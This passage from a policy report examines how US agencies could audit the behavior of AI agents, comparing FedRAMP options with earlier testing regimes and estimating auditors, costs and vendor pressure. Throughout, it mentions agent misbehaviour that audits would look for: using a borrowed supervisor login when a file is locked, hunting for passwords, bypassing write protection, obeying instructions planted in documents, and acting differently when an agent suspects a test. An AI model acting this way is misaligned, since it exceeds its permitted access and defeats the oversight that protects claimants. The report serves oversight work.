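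Vendors would also need a reason to take part. GSA sets the criteria for which services FedRAMP reviews first, so it could prioritize agents with a disclosed audit. But priority matters less now that final reviews take under 30 days, and demand from agencies would probably be a stronger incentive. If a few large agencies gave preference in their solicitations to agents with a recent audit, vendors would have a commercial reason to get one.

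### Leaving the tests to agencies

FedRAMP could also leave behavioral testing entirely to agencies. Each agency would test the agent with its own instructions, tools and records, which gives the most relevant evidence. No general finding from FedRAMP could displace an agency's specific one, and FedRAMP could stay focused on security.

The drawback is that agencies would repeat each other's work. If 20 agencies each paid $150,000 to audit the same agent, the total would be $3 million. One shared audit at that price, followed by 20 local tests at $50,000 each, would cost $1.15 million. The shared audit could cover general behavior, such as whether the agent looks for passwords when blocked, and the local tests could cover each agency's own forms and rules.

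Many agencies might also not test at all. The Alliance for Digital Innovation told FedRAMP in 2024 that several agencies did not sponsor any of the cloud services they used and relied on other departments for the initial work and the monitoring. In June 2026, GAO recommended that the State Department, VA and SBA fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). Agencies that haven't fully implemented the security monitoring already required of them are unlikely to start a demanding new kind of test on their own.

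### What the FedRAMP Authorization Act permits

All three designs appear to be lawful, but the Act allows FedRAMP itself to require only part of a behavioral audit.

Under the Act, the FedRAMP Board sets and updates the requirements for security authorizations, consistent with NIST's standards. The Board could therefore add an indicator without a new law if the behavior is clearly connected to security. Borrowed logins and planted instructions qualify most easily. Young also supports this by naming insider threats and "errors of omission and commission" among the threats FedRAMP should consider, and by allowing expert-led "red team" tests at any point during or after certification. A required test for unequal treatment of claimants would be much harder to justify, because the Act concerns the security of cloud services.

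NIST has not published its overlays for agents, so the Board would have to base an indicator on general controls such as limits on access. These controls are enough to support a requirement to measure and disclose, but a specific limit on failures would be easier to defend once NIST had described how to test an agent.

A voluntary audit raises fewer legal questions. FedRAMP change notices can already include any information the vendor considers relevant. Under M-24-15, the Board may also create designations short of full authorization and list them on the marketplace. A "behavioral audit disclosed" label would be a new use of that power, though a modest one if FedRAMP certified nothing about the result. The vendor could include tests for unequal treatment in the same report, since FedRAMP would not require them.

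Agencies can test on their own because the Act leaves agency heads responsible for their security needs under FISMA. OMB notes in M-24-15 that FedRAMP does not replace requirements from other laws or OMB policies in areas such as privacy and records. If a vendor cites the limit on requests for additional information, the agency can claim a "demonstrable need". OMB's example is a legal requirement that applies to the agency's use of the system. The benefits agency could point to its duty to test high-impact AI. An agency whose coding agent is not labeled high-impact would have a weaker case and should rely on its contract.

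FedRAMP should start with disclosed audits, because it could publish a standard format without waiting for NIST. After a year, it would know what the audits cost and how often a new model changed the results. The Board could then require the tests that had proved useful, but only for behavior that clearly affects security and only for agents that can act on federal data. Agencies would still need to test how an agent behaves with their own instructions and tools, and FedRAMP should say so in the rule.

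## What earlier testing requirements achieved

Behavioral audits of AI agents are too new to have a track record, but governments have long made other tests a condition of buying or using technology. The US programs for encryption, accessibility and defense contractors' cybersecurity have run for years and produced figures on compliance or delay. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia also have rules specifically for automated systems.

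### Encryption modules under FIPS 140

When a federal agency requires encryption, it must use encryption hardware or software, called a cryptographic module, that has been validated under the FIPS 140 standard. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the government treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plain text. Accredited independent laboratories test the modules, and NIST and a Canadian agency review the results. The vendor normally pays, and ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates the cost at $200,000 or more over 18 to 30 months.

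Vendors do take part in the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which has validated more than 5,000 modules since 1995. Apple, Google and Samsung all had products under review in November 2026. But the process is slow. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that testing and validation have taken up to two years, while vendors release new software every few weeks or months. They blame the delays on limited staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation.

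Much of the delay can be time spent waiting for a review to begin. One Amazon module spent at least 377 days on NIST's list before it reached the final stage in June 2026. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a site that tracks the list daily, shows that the module waited 329 of those days for its review to begin. The review and the comments that followed took the other 48.

The queue seems to have shortened since the summer. FedRAMP counted 285 modules in review in July 2026 and another 234 still in laboratories. NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 183 on November 20, although FedRAMP may have counted differently. About a quarter of the modules NIST named were waiting for a laboratory to resolve reviewers' comments, so extra government staff would not have removed the whole delay.

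NIST also gave up some rigor to clear the backlog. In June 2024 it began issuing interim validations for modules submitted before 2024. These last two years instead of five, and atsec, a company that tests modules, says they give less assurance because the reviews are less thorough.

### Approved versions that are out of date

A validation covers one version of a module. NIST acknowledges that a security patch can invalidate it, so an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a patched one that is no longer validated. The same problem affects Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) reports a survey in which about 61% of participants agreed that evaluation took too long compared with a product's life cycle. One complained that approval covers a single release, "which is years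 old by the time certification is obtained".

FedRAMP's *Focusing on Delivery* (2025) announced a policy that usually puts fixes for known flaws first, even when the fixed version has not been validated. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), cloud providers may use the "update stream" of a validated module, meaning its later patched versions. Providers must document which cryptographic modules they use. Depending on the class of certification, FedRAMP permits, recommends or requires the use of validated modules or their update streams.

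On October 5, FedRAMP added that the old validation does not cover a new algorithm introduced by an update. On October 14, it proposed further changes to the rules on module use and asked for comments.

An agency that lets small fixes to an AI agent skip a full audit would have to define "small" differently than for cryptographic modules. A patched cryptographic module should still produce the same output from the same key and input, so a laboratory can compare that output with known answers. Replacing an agent's model can change how the agent behaves, so it is more like adding a new algorithm than applying a patch.

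The retirement of the older standard, FIPS 140-2, led to more exceptions. NIST set September 21, 2026 as the last day on which agencies could choose FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems. Existing systems could keep them. Many replacement modules were still awaiting validation, so FedRAMP gave cloud providers three options: switch to a different validated module, keep the old one, or adopt the replacement before its validation was complete. Providers that chose either of the last two options had to track the risk as an open vulnerability.

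The U.S. Election Assistance Commission made a separate exception for voting machines. Its *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) allows retired modules case by case in systems submitted before January 1, 2027. The commission reasoned that it could not expect manufacturers to replace a module in the middle of certification.

NIST is now automating part of the process. Laboratories will submit their evidence in a standard format, and software will find missing items before a person starts the review. Celi and colleagues still expect to need people for some checks, such as catching a network switch submitted as a software module. A standard format for behavioral audits would be easier to introduce now than after hundreds of evaluators have developed their own.

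### Accessibility under Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal technology to be accessible to people with disabilities. Vendors pay to test their own products and report whether each one supports, partially supports or does not support the standards. GSA's *Understanding Vendor Claims in Accessibility Conformance Reports for Section 508 Conformance* advises buyers to verify these claims by independent testing "whenever possible". The agency pays for any such testing.

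In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, fewer than 30% of agencies said they almost always verify that what a vendor delivers is accessible. On a five-point scale, agencies averaged 3.44 for including accessibility in their purchasing, but only 2.00 for testing and fixing products and 1.96 for actual conformance. Government Executive's *Agencies still struggle with online accessibility, GSA says* (2025) reported that the previous year's results were also poor, 26 years after Congress added the current requirements.

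The figures come from the agencies themselves, and about half of the 60 agencies had no way to track test results for most kinds of technology. For those that did report, the share tested varied widely:

| Technology | Tested in the past year | Fully accessible, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% |
| Software | 5% | 47% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% |

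Hardware had the best result, but agencies tested only 4% of it. GSA warns that agencies that test more of their technology tend to report lower conformance, so a high score can mean that an agency tested very little. Only 37% of the most-viewed public web pages fully conformed.

The same could happen with behavioral audits. An agency that audits only its three safest agents would report better results than one that audits all 30 of its agents. OMB could make this visible by publishing each agency's results together with the share of its eligible agents that it has audited.

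The model cards that agencies now collect from AI vendors resemble these accessibility reports, because in both cases the buyer mostly relies on the seller's account. But unchecked claims about an agent's behavior are even less likely to be corrected. A blind person who can't use a form will notice the problem and can complain, while a claimant has no way of knowing that an agent opened a file with a supervisor's login.

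GSA recommends that Congress strengthen enforcement and that agencies include accessibility in their risk management. It has also held a session on adding accessibility to the authorization to operate (ATO) process, where an official could also require a behavioral audit.

### Cybersecurity certification for defense contractors

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check whether contractors protect sensitive information. Contractors pay for the assessment, and a company without a required certificate can't win the contract.

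In the current phase, the department can require contractors to assess themselves. A second phase would have required many of them to hire independent assessors from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended it in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that officials feared the second phase would drive companies out of defense work, and that an estimate put the cost to small businesses at over $7 billion. A task force had 60 days to review the program, and Secureframe (2026), a compliance company, expected the task force's report by early October. The second phase was still on hold on August 31, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

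People in the industry disagree about whether there were enough assessors. In Host (2026), *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, experts said the CMMC program had around 100 assessment firms and needed thousands. In June, PreVeil counted 105 firms and about 1,600 certificates for Level 2, the main level, and expected 100,000 contractors to need an assessment over three years. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* gives a lower estimate of demand.

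Two other companies dispute that a shortage of assessors is to blame. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors used only 8% of their capacity of 1,496 assessments in one month, mainly because contractors weren't ready. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* calls the shortage "essentially a non-issue" and expects 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year earlier than the department had planned. All four companies sell compliance products or services, so none is neutral.

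Both accounts may be partly right. ISI says assessors spend much of their time on advice and practice assessments, so they could be fully booked while completing few real ones. But even if they reached ISI's full capacity every month, they would complete only about 54,000 assessments in three years, well below both estimates of demand.

Self-assessment has its own weaknesses. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys in which contractors were more confident about their security than their evidence justified. The government can sue companies that make false claims to win federal money. Summit 7 reports that more than 100 such cases are said to be pending, but that none had led to a settlement in 2026.

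The planned certification requirement still had some effect after its suspension. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, most respondents already had certification or were still working toward it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

CMMC assessors examine a company's security practices, which change more slowly than an AI agent does. But an audit rule for agents could fail for the same political reason. If the government bars every unaudited agent on one date and half of its suppliers aren't ready, it will probably postpone the date. It would be safer to require audits of a few dangerous agents first and add others as auditors become available.

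### Impact assessments in Canada and public records in the UK

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. A department that automates all or part of an administrative decision must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. At the second level and above, the department must also arrange a peer review, for example by an academic, a specialist from another government body or a contractor. The department does the assessment and pays for it.

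By spring 2024 the government had published fewer than 20 assessments, while researchers at Western University had counted about 300 government projects involving AI or automation. Many of those projects were older or made no decisions about people, so the gap overstates the failure to comply. The directive would clearly cover the benefits agent but, like the American high-impact label, would probably not cover a coding agent that can delete a database. It also sets no standard test for peer reviewers to run, so two reviewers could check the same agent for different problems.

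Since February 2024, the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required central government departments to describe their algorithmic tools in published records. By January 2025 only 33 records were public, which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized. Like the US inventory, this count can't show how many tools were missing. A department can also complete a record without running a new test, so even full compliance would reveal little about how an agent behaves when it loses access to a file.

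### Australia's rules for AI agents

Australia has the closest match to a behavioral audit. On June 4, 2026, its Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. One part, called AGT.6, tells agencies to evaluate agents continuously. The Digital Transformation Agency introduces all four of its criteria with the word "must":

| Criterion | What agencies must evaluate | Possible test of the benefits agent |
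|---|---|---|
| AGT.6.1 | Robustness against unexpected inputs or scenarios | Lock a file and see whether the agent respects its access limits |
| AGT.6.2 | Interaction with tools | Check that it looks up the right claimant, and that it recovers if the wage service fails |
| AGT.6.3 | Interaction with its environment | Put hidden instructions in a scanned letter |
| AGT.6.4 | Interaction with memory | See whether it carries one claimant's earnings into another's case |

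The tests in the last column are illustrations, but the agency's details support them. The agency's first criterion includes checking that agents stay within their "constraints and access controls", which would cover the borrowed login. The agency also calls for periodic revalidation. One method it suggests, comparing an agent's results with known correct answers, would again fail to detect a misused login.

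Agencies must also make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, provide human oversight, explain how the system reaches decisions and monitor agents continuously. The Digital Transformation Agency lists, among the things monitoring "may include", checking whether an agent that is barred from deleting e-mails or audit logs keeps to that limit, so agencies can choose other methods.

The agency only recommends a central "control tower" to oversee all agents and a software layer to coordinate them. Its rules for managing an agent's memory are also recommendations, though agencies must test how an agent uses its memory.

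It isn't entirely clear how binding the "must" criteria are. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* calls the whole document "best practice guidance" but says agencies are "expected to apply" it. The evaluation criteria do not require an outside tester or set a number of runs, a pass mark or a penalty. A benefits agency could run 20 of its own scenarios each quarter, choose its own pass mark and reasonably claim to comply.

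The addendum is only six months old, so it is too early to judge its effect, but an earlier Australian rule gives some reason for caution. Many agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but *AI transparency in practice* concluded that the statements were harder to find than they should be. Very few could be reached through the kind of link the Digital Transformation Agency recommends.

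### How AI agents compare

A testing requirement is more likely to work if others can repeat the test, the tested object stays the same, skipping the test has consequences, and the queue keeps pace with demand. None of the six programs has all four:

| Program | Repeatable test | Fixed object | Penalty for skipping it | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | Yes | One version of a module | Agencies may not rely on the encryption | Up to two years |
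| Section 508 | Yes | A product, though web pages change often | Seldom enforced | No central queue, but most software goes untested |
| CMMC | Largely | A company's practices | Loss of contracts, with the independent assessment on hold | Disputed |
| Canada | Standard questionnaire, but reviews vary | A system at launch | None automatic | No central queue |
| United Kingdom | No test | A description of a tool | None automatic | No central queue |
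| Australia | Each agency designs its own | A changing agent, evaluated continuously | None named | No central queue |

A behavioral audit can meet the first condition if the evaluator keeps the scenarios and reports a failure rate with its margin of error. Two honest evaluators may still get different rates, which seldom happens in encryption testing, but enough runs keep the difference small.

Penalties are harder to get right. Section 508 shows that vendors may not meet a contract requirement if agencies don't check it. In the CMMC program, the penalty was so costly that the Defense Department suspended the requirement before it took full effect. For the benefits agent, the smaller remedies already suggested for the contract and the ATO, such as removing the agent's access to a folder, are more likely to survive pressure from vendors and the agency itself.

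The greatest difference between AI agents and encryption modules is how often they change. If a vendor replaces its model every two months, an agent that waited two years for approval would be 12 models out of date. A three-week audit would avoid most of this delay, but only if an evaluator could start immediately. Fully auditing every new model for 1,000 such agents would require 6,000 audits a year, whereas the encryption program has validated just over 5,000 modules in three decades.

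A single national laboratory for agents would probably have a worse backlog than FIPS 140 validation does. Agencies could reduce the backlog by rerunning their own test scenarios automatically and requiring full audits only when an agent that can do serious damage gets a new model. They also need a rule for late audits. FedRAMP let cloud providers use encryption modules that were still awaiting validation if they tracked the risk, but tracking a risk doesn't stop an agent from misusing a login. Until its audit is finished, the new version of the benefits agent should only draft decisions and should not have access to shared folders.

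## Finding the people and money for the audits

An agency may be willing to restrict a new version of its agent for a few weeks while it waits for an audit, but probably not for a year, so it needs auditors who can start soon. No federal office now has the job of auditing AI agents. Six kinds of organization could do part of it:

| Organization | What it could test or check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
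| FedRAMP | Whether an audit report is complete and matches the certified version | Its own testers, and time for more reviews |
| CAISI | The models that agents run on | Spare staff, and a mandate to test agencies' own agents |
| GSA's model-testing service | How different models handle the same requests | The agency's tools and records |
| Agency test teams | The agent as employees will use it, with real case files | Time, and usually experience with behavioral evaluations |
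| Security assessors | Access limits, logs and resistance to planted instructions | Methods for testing an agent that nobody is attacking |
| Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research | Whether a model cheats, deceives or gets around limits | Enough people, and permission to read claimants' files |

### Who is available

FedRAMP is much smaller than it was two years ago. In its public roadmap, FedRAMP (2025) reports that it had 80 staff in January 2025, 20 in July and 28 by the end of September. Its budget fell from about $24 million in fiscal 2024 to $11 million in 2025 and $10 million in 2026. It planned to grow to 43 people in 2026, but ProPublica later reported a staff of roughly two dozen.

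FedRAMP has had difficulty hiring even when it had the money. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Launches Hiring Push as 2026 Rules Near Finalization* describes FedRAMP's plan to hire 15 people for two-year terms, starting with four lead engineers. By late July it had made one offer, because it could initially consider only applicants eligible for veterans' preference, MeriTalk reports. GSA put FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, on leave for publicly criticizing the preference and reinstated him in August, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026).

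FedRAMP received only 27 submissions in the first 20x pilot, and Waterman said afterwards that the program "didn't have the staff for it". FedRAMP could perhaps check that vendors' audit reports are complete, but it could not run the tests itself.

CAISI, NIST's AI testing center, has more of the right skills. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for the center. The increase would pay for 34 new positions, including five for AI evaluation scientists. NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluations of leading models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it.

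CAISI's evaluations also have a different purpose. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name, says they focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the center works with other agencies on evaluation methods, so it could design a standard test for borrowed logins that agencies would run themselves.

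Even that may be too much for CAISI now. Its director resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

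Congress may provide more money through a bill that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a July hearing that the center probably needs close to $100 million. At the same hearing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that expert testers can easily earn more in the private sector. NIST's budget lists salaries of $143,913 and $169,279 for the new evaluation scientists. Kratsios suggested recruiting people for temporary "tours of duty", which might attract some who would not give up a private career.

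Since August 2025, GSA has run USAi, a free service where agencies can try and compare models from several developers. It can help the benefits agency choose a model, but the agency would still need its own copy of the records system to test how an agent handles a locked file.

The agency's own staff know the work best, and many already have permission to read claimants' files. But they have other duties, and few are likely to have run a behavioral evaluation.

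There are more security assessors. Eleven firms took part in the first 20x pilot (FedRAMP, 2025), and around 100 can assess defense contractors. They already know how to work with government evidence and confidential systems, so training them in behavioral evaluation may be faster than creating a new profession. But they have a conflict of interest when they are paid by the vendor they are assessing.

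METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, already have much of the expertise an audit needs. But AI developers want the same specialists, so agencies would have to compete for their time.

### How many auditors agencies would need

Suppose an audit takes four person-weeks and a full-time auditor works 46 weeks a year. Auditing each of Veterans Affairs' 90 deployed high-impact uses once would take 360 person-weeks, or nearly eight people for a year. The table applies the same assumptions to the roughly 430 high-impact uses reported government-wide for 2025, some of them not yet deployed, and to a hypothetical 1,000 agents that can take consequential actions without approval.

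| What agencies audit | One audit each | Two a year | Six a year, for a new model every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs' 90 uses | 8 people | 16 | 47 |
| About 430 high-impact uses | 37 people | 75 | 224 |
| 1,000 agents | 87 people | 174 | 522 |

The first two rows include many uses that are not agents. For example, a tool that marks suspicious spots in a colonoscopy can't use someone else's login, so it needs an accuracy test instead of a behavioral audit. If one in five of Veterans Affairs' 90 uses were an agent, a single round of audits would take less than two full-time people. But those rows also leave out coding agents and office assistants without the high-impact label. Nobody can make a much better estimate until the inventory shows which uses are agents.

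The staffing estimate also depends on the four-week assumption. A first audit of the benefits agent could take longer, because someone would have to copy the records system, write 1,300 scenarios and check the grader. If first audits took ten weeks, one round at Veterans Affairs would need about 20 people.

Repeat audits should be much faster. Once the scenarios exist, reading the 215 selected transcripts takes about 36 hours, so one person could test a new version in roughly a week. If Veterans Affairs ran one four-week audit and five one-week repeats for each of its 90 uses, it would need about 18 people a year instead of 47.

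Monthly transcript reviews could take more time than the audits. The benefits agent's review takes 280 hours a month, or 84 person-weeks a year, the same time as 21 four-week audits. Most agents handle far fewer cases. If an agent handles 1,000 a month and the automated reader flags 11, staff could read those and 50 others in about ten hours a month, or about three person-weeks a year.

### What an audit might cost

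Published prices for comparable assessments are scarce. The law requires FedRAMP to review what independent assessors charge, but it has had no information on those costs because vendors hire the assessors directly, according to its *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed making vendors and assessors report the prices. Commenters objected that this was private business information, and some warned that companies might falsify the figures. FedRAMP dropped the plan the next month, according to its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026).

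Coalfire's *FedRAMP Opens the Door to Charging CSPs* cites an average of $2 million for a vendor's initial authorization under the older process. Coalfire, an assessment firm, does not name the study behind the figure. The total also includes specialized employees, advice and security tools, so it is a poor guide to the price of the assessment alone. If agencies hired behavioral auditors themselves, they could publish what they paid.

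NIST's budget gives a better basis for an estimate. The $16 million increase for CAISI would fund 25 person-years of work in the first year, or about $640,000 per person-year. At that rate, a four-week audit would cost about $56,000. Only about $5 million of the increase is for pay and benefits, which would come to about $18,000 per audit. The rest covers things like research contracts, equipment and utilities. The $150,000 assumed for an audit in earlier examples would pay for nearly 11 weeks of work at NIST's full rate.

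At $56,000 per audit, auditing each of Veterans Affairs' 90 uses once would cost about $5 million. Auditing all 430 high-impact uses once would cost about $24 million, more than twice FedRAMP's annual budget.

The computing for one audit is relatively cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. At that price, 1,300 scenarios would cost about $2,400. Long cases or a more expensive model could multiply that figure, but the auditors' time would probably still cost more.

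### Auditing the model once and each agent briefly

Many agents run on the same few base models, which developers supply and vendors or agencies then equip with instructions and tools. One team could audit each base model and share the findings with every agency. Each agency would then need only a short test of its own agent.

An audit of the base model can't replace the local test because the tester has to invent the instructions, tools and files, and the results depend on all three. In Lim and Neo's experiment, for example, a single written rule sharply reduced how often the models got around a write-protected file.

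Suppose an audit finds that a base model misuses a login in 1 of 1,000 runs. One agency tells its agent to refer locked files to a supervisor. Another tells its agent to finish every claim by the end of the day and gives it a shared folder with 40 passwords. Nobody could tell from the base-model audit how often either agent would misuse a login.

An agency can use a bad result for the base model to decide what to test first. For example, if the model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, an agency whose agent reads letters from the public should start with that. A good result deserves less weight, because the agency's deadlines or tools may bring out behavior that the tester never saw.

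The local test should cover the agency's own prohibitions and every tool that can change, send or delete something. It needs as many independent runs as a full audit to meet the same threshold, but the agency can save time by replaying closed cases, reusing scenarios and using software to run and grade the tests.

### Reusing tests done for other reasons

Others already test base models, and three recent arrangements could give agencies some of the evidence they need.

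The first is early access for the government. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A federal team could use that time to run standard tests for borrowed logins and false reports, so that agencies had the results on release day. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and a benefits agency can't rely on a test without knowing what the testers did.

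AI developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators may publish their findings, subject to some redactions, and OpenAI can request delays. They can study a model more closely than an agency could, but they won't see how it behaves with the agency's records system.

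This work also requires specialists, who are in short supply. Six people doing four-week audits could complete 69 a year, too few to cover each of Veterans Affairs' 90 uses once. Agencies would get more from these specialists by having them write shared scenarios and train other testers than by hiring them for every local test.

A third source will be the audits required by an Illinois law signed in July 2026, the first state law of its kind. Large developers of leading models must have independent audits every year starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could save agencies from investigating the same developer repeatedly. But an audit may come months before or after the release of the model an agency wants to use, and the law does not require an audit of the agency's own agent.

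Before relying on this evidence, an agency should ask for the same details it would require in a written finding from its own auditor. If the evaluators can't share them, the agency should run the test itself.

### Matching the effort to the risk

Agencies can reduce the work further by sorting agents into tiers based on what they can access and how much harm they could cause. Access alone isn't enough to determine the tier. Two coding agents may both be able to delete a database, but one database might hold benefit records and the other a list of books in the agency's library.

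The highest tier would include agents that decide benefits, make payments, affect health or safety, or can destroy important records. The middle tier would cover agents whose mistakes usually do less damage or are easier to repair, such as an assistant that can send mail to a limited set of contacts. The lowest tier would cover agents that can take only minor actions, such as booking meetings with people outside the agency.

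For the lowest tier, software could run 300 scenarios on each new version. If it flagged 5% of them, a person would need about two and a half hours to read the 15 transcripts, or roughly two days a year for six versions. Running the tests for 600 such agents would cost about $2 million a year at the price in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The table shows how the 1,000 hypothetical agents might divide:

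| Work in one year | Assumptions | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared audits of base models | 10 models, six versions each, four weeks per version | 240 |
| Highest tier | 100 agents, with one four-week audit and five one-week repeats | 900 |
| Middle tier | 300 agents, with two one-week tests | 600 |
| Lowest tier | 600 agents, with automated tests and two days of reading | 240 |
| Monthly transcript reviews in the upper two tiers | 10 very busy agents at 84 weeks each, and 390 others at three weeks | 2,010 |

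The audits would need about 43 full-time people, compared with 522 for six full audits of every agent. The transcript reviews would need another 44. Agency staff could do most of that reading, since they know the work and many already have permission to see the files.

Auditing only the base models and the highest tier would be a sensible start. It would take about 25 people and cost roughly $16 million a year at NIST's rate, about the same as the increase NIST has requested for CAISI. That increase is for other work, so Congress or the agencies would have to fund the audits separately.

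The team would also have to recruit better than FedRAMP has. One model is FedRAMP's first rotational employee, who came from another agency for four to six months to learn FedRAMP's methods and bring them back to that agency. An audit team could combine permanent evaluators with agency staff on similar rotations, so that each agency gradually gained people who could run its local tests.

The government should limit the first round to what this team can finish promptly, because a late audit is hard to act on. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP began questioning the security of a Microsoft cloud product in 2020, when agencies were already allowed to use it. By late 2024, reviewers still lacked the information they wanted, yet they felt they had little choice but to authorize the product, largely because it was in use across the government. The agency would find it similarly hard to stop using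 the benefits agent if the first audit arrived after the agent had handled claims for two years.

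## Keeping the audit independent of vendors, agencies and politics

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of e-mail and office services for sensitive data, spread through the government before FedRAMP had finished reviewing it. Much of the pressure on that review came from Microsoft and from an agency that already used the product. A behavioral audit of an AI agent would face similar pressure from vendors and agencies, as well as from political leaders who can decide which behavior counts as bad.

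### The Microsoft GCC High case

ProPublica reported the story in March 2026, using internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department did its own review of GCC High. In early 2020 its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved the product, and the department soon deployed it widely. Her approval also put GCC High on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process", which was valuable advertising. FedRAMP's own review began that April.

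The reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypts data that moves between servers. Microsoft replied that this was too challenging, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of the e-mail service alone. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption and decryption happen. FedRAMP team members said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison, blamed FedRAMP, saying, "There was always something missing because there was no standard."

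Two firms that Microsoft had hired to assess GCC High, Coalfire and Kratos, also had doubts. According to a former reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise concerns confidentially because it knew they might not criticize a paying client in an official report. Kratos still recommended the product. The firm denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams.

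By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. Its interim director ended the review and told the company to start over. At a meeting that December, Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, took Microsoft's side and criticized FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there.

A new FedRAMP team restarted the review of GCC High in 2024. It finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. The team had noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

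Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between the job and her decisions, and ProPublica presents no evidence of a deal. Microsoft also says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions of the authorization. GSA didn't answer questions about GCC High, but it says FedRAMP now has stronger oversight.

ProPublica does not report that the missing diagrams led to a breach, but the review did miss that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain its government cloud systems, including GCC High. The security plan didn't mention them, and the Justice Department barred non-citizens from such work. Justice officials learned of the practice in 2025 from an earlier ProPublica article. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020, and it has since ended the practice. The Pentagon sent the company a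 "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust", ProPublica reported.

### Pressure from vendors

GSA told ProPublica that being paid by vendors creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards. Some assessors surely meet those standards, and by the reviewer's account Coalfire and Kratos warned FedRAMP. But agencies that relied on the official assessment would not have seen that warning.

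An evaluator of AI agents has more room to please a client than a security assessor does, because more of the result depends on judgment. Suppose the benefits agent uses a supervisor's login in six of 1,260 test runs, and the limit is two. If the evaluator excludes four of those runs because the agent seemed to suspect a test, the agent passes, and the evaluator may even believe the exclusion is fair.

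The argument over missing diagrams could also recur. There is no federal standard for what an agent's transcript must contain, so a vendor could hand over tool calls without the instructions and say in good faith that it had supplied everything. The agency can list each required part in the contract and set a date after which missing evidence counts as a failed audit.

Vendors can also tune a product to a known test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A vendor of AI agents could tune its product with less deliberate cheating, by training the agent on every scenario it failed. The vendor may see those scenarios whenever a test runs through its cloud service.

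An agency can check whether an agent has been tuned to old scenarios by mixing them with new ones of similar difficulty. If the agent fails eight of 1,300 runs divided equally between old and new scenarios, the chance that all eight failures would be on new scenarios without any tuning is 1 in 256.

### Pressure from the purchasing agency

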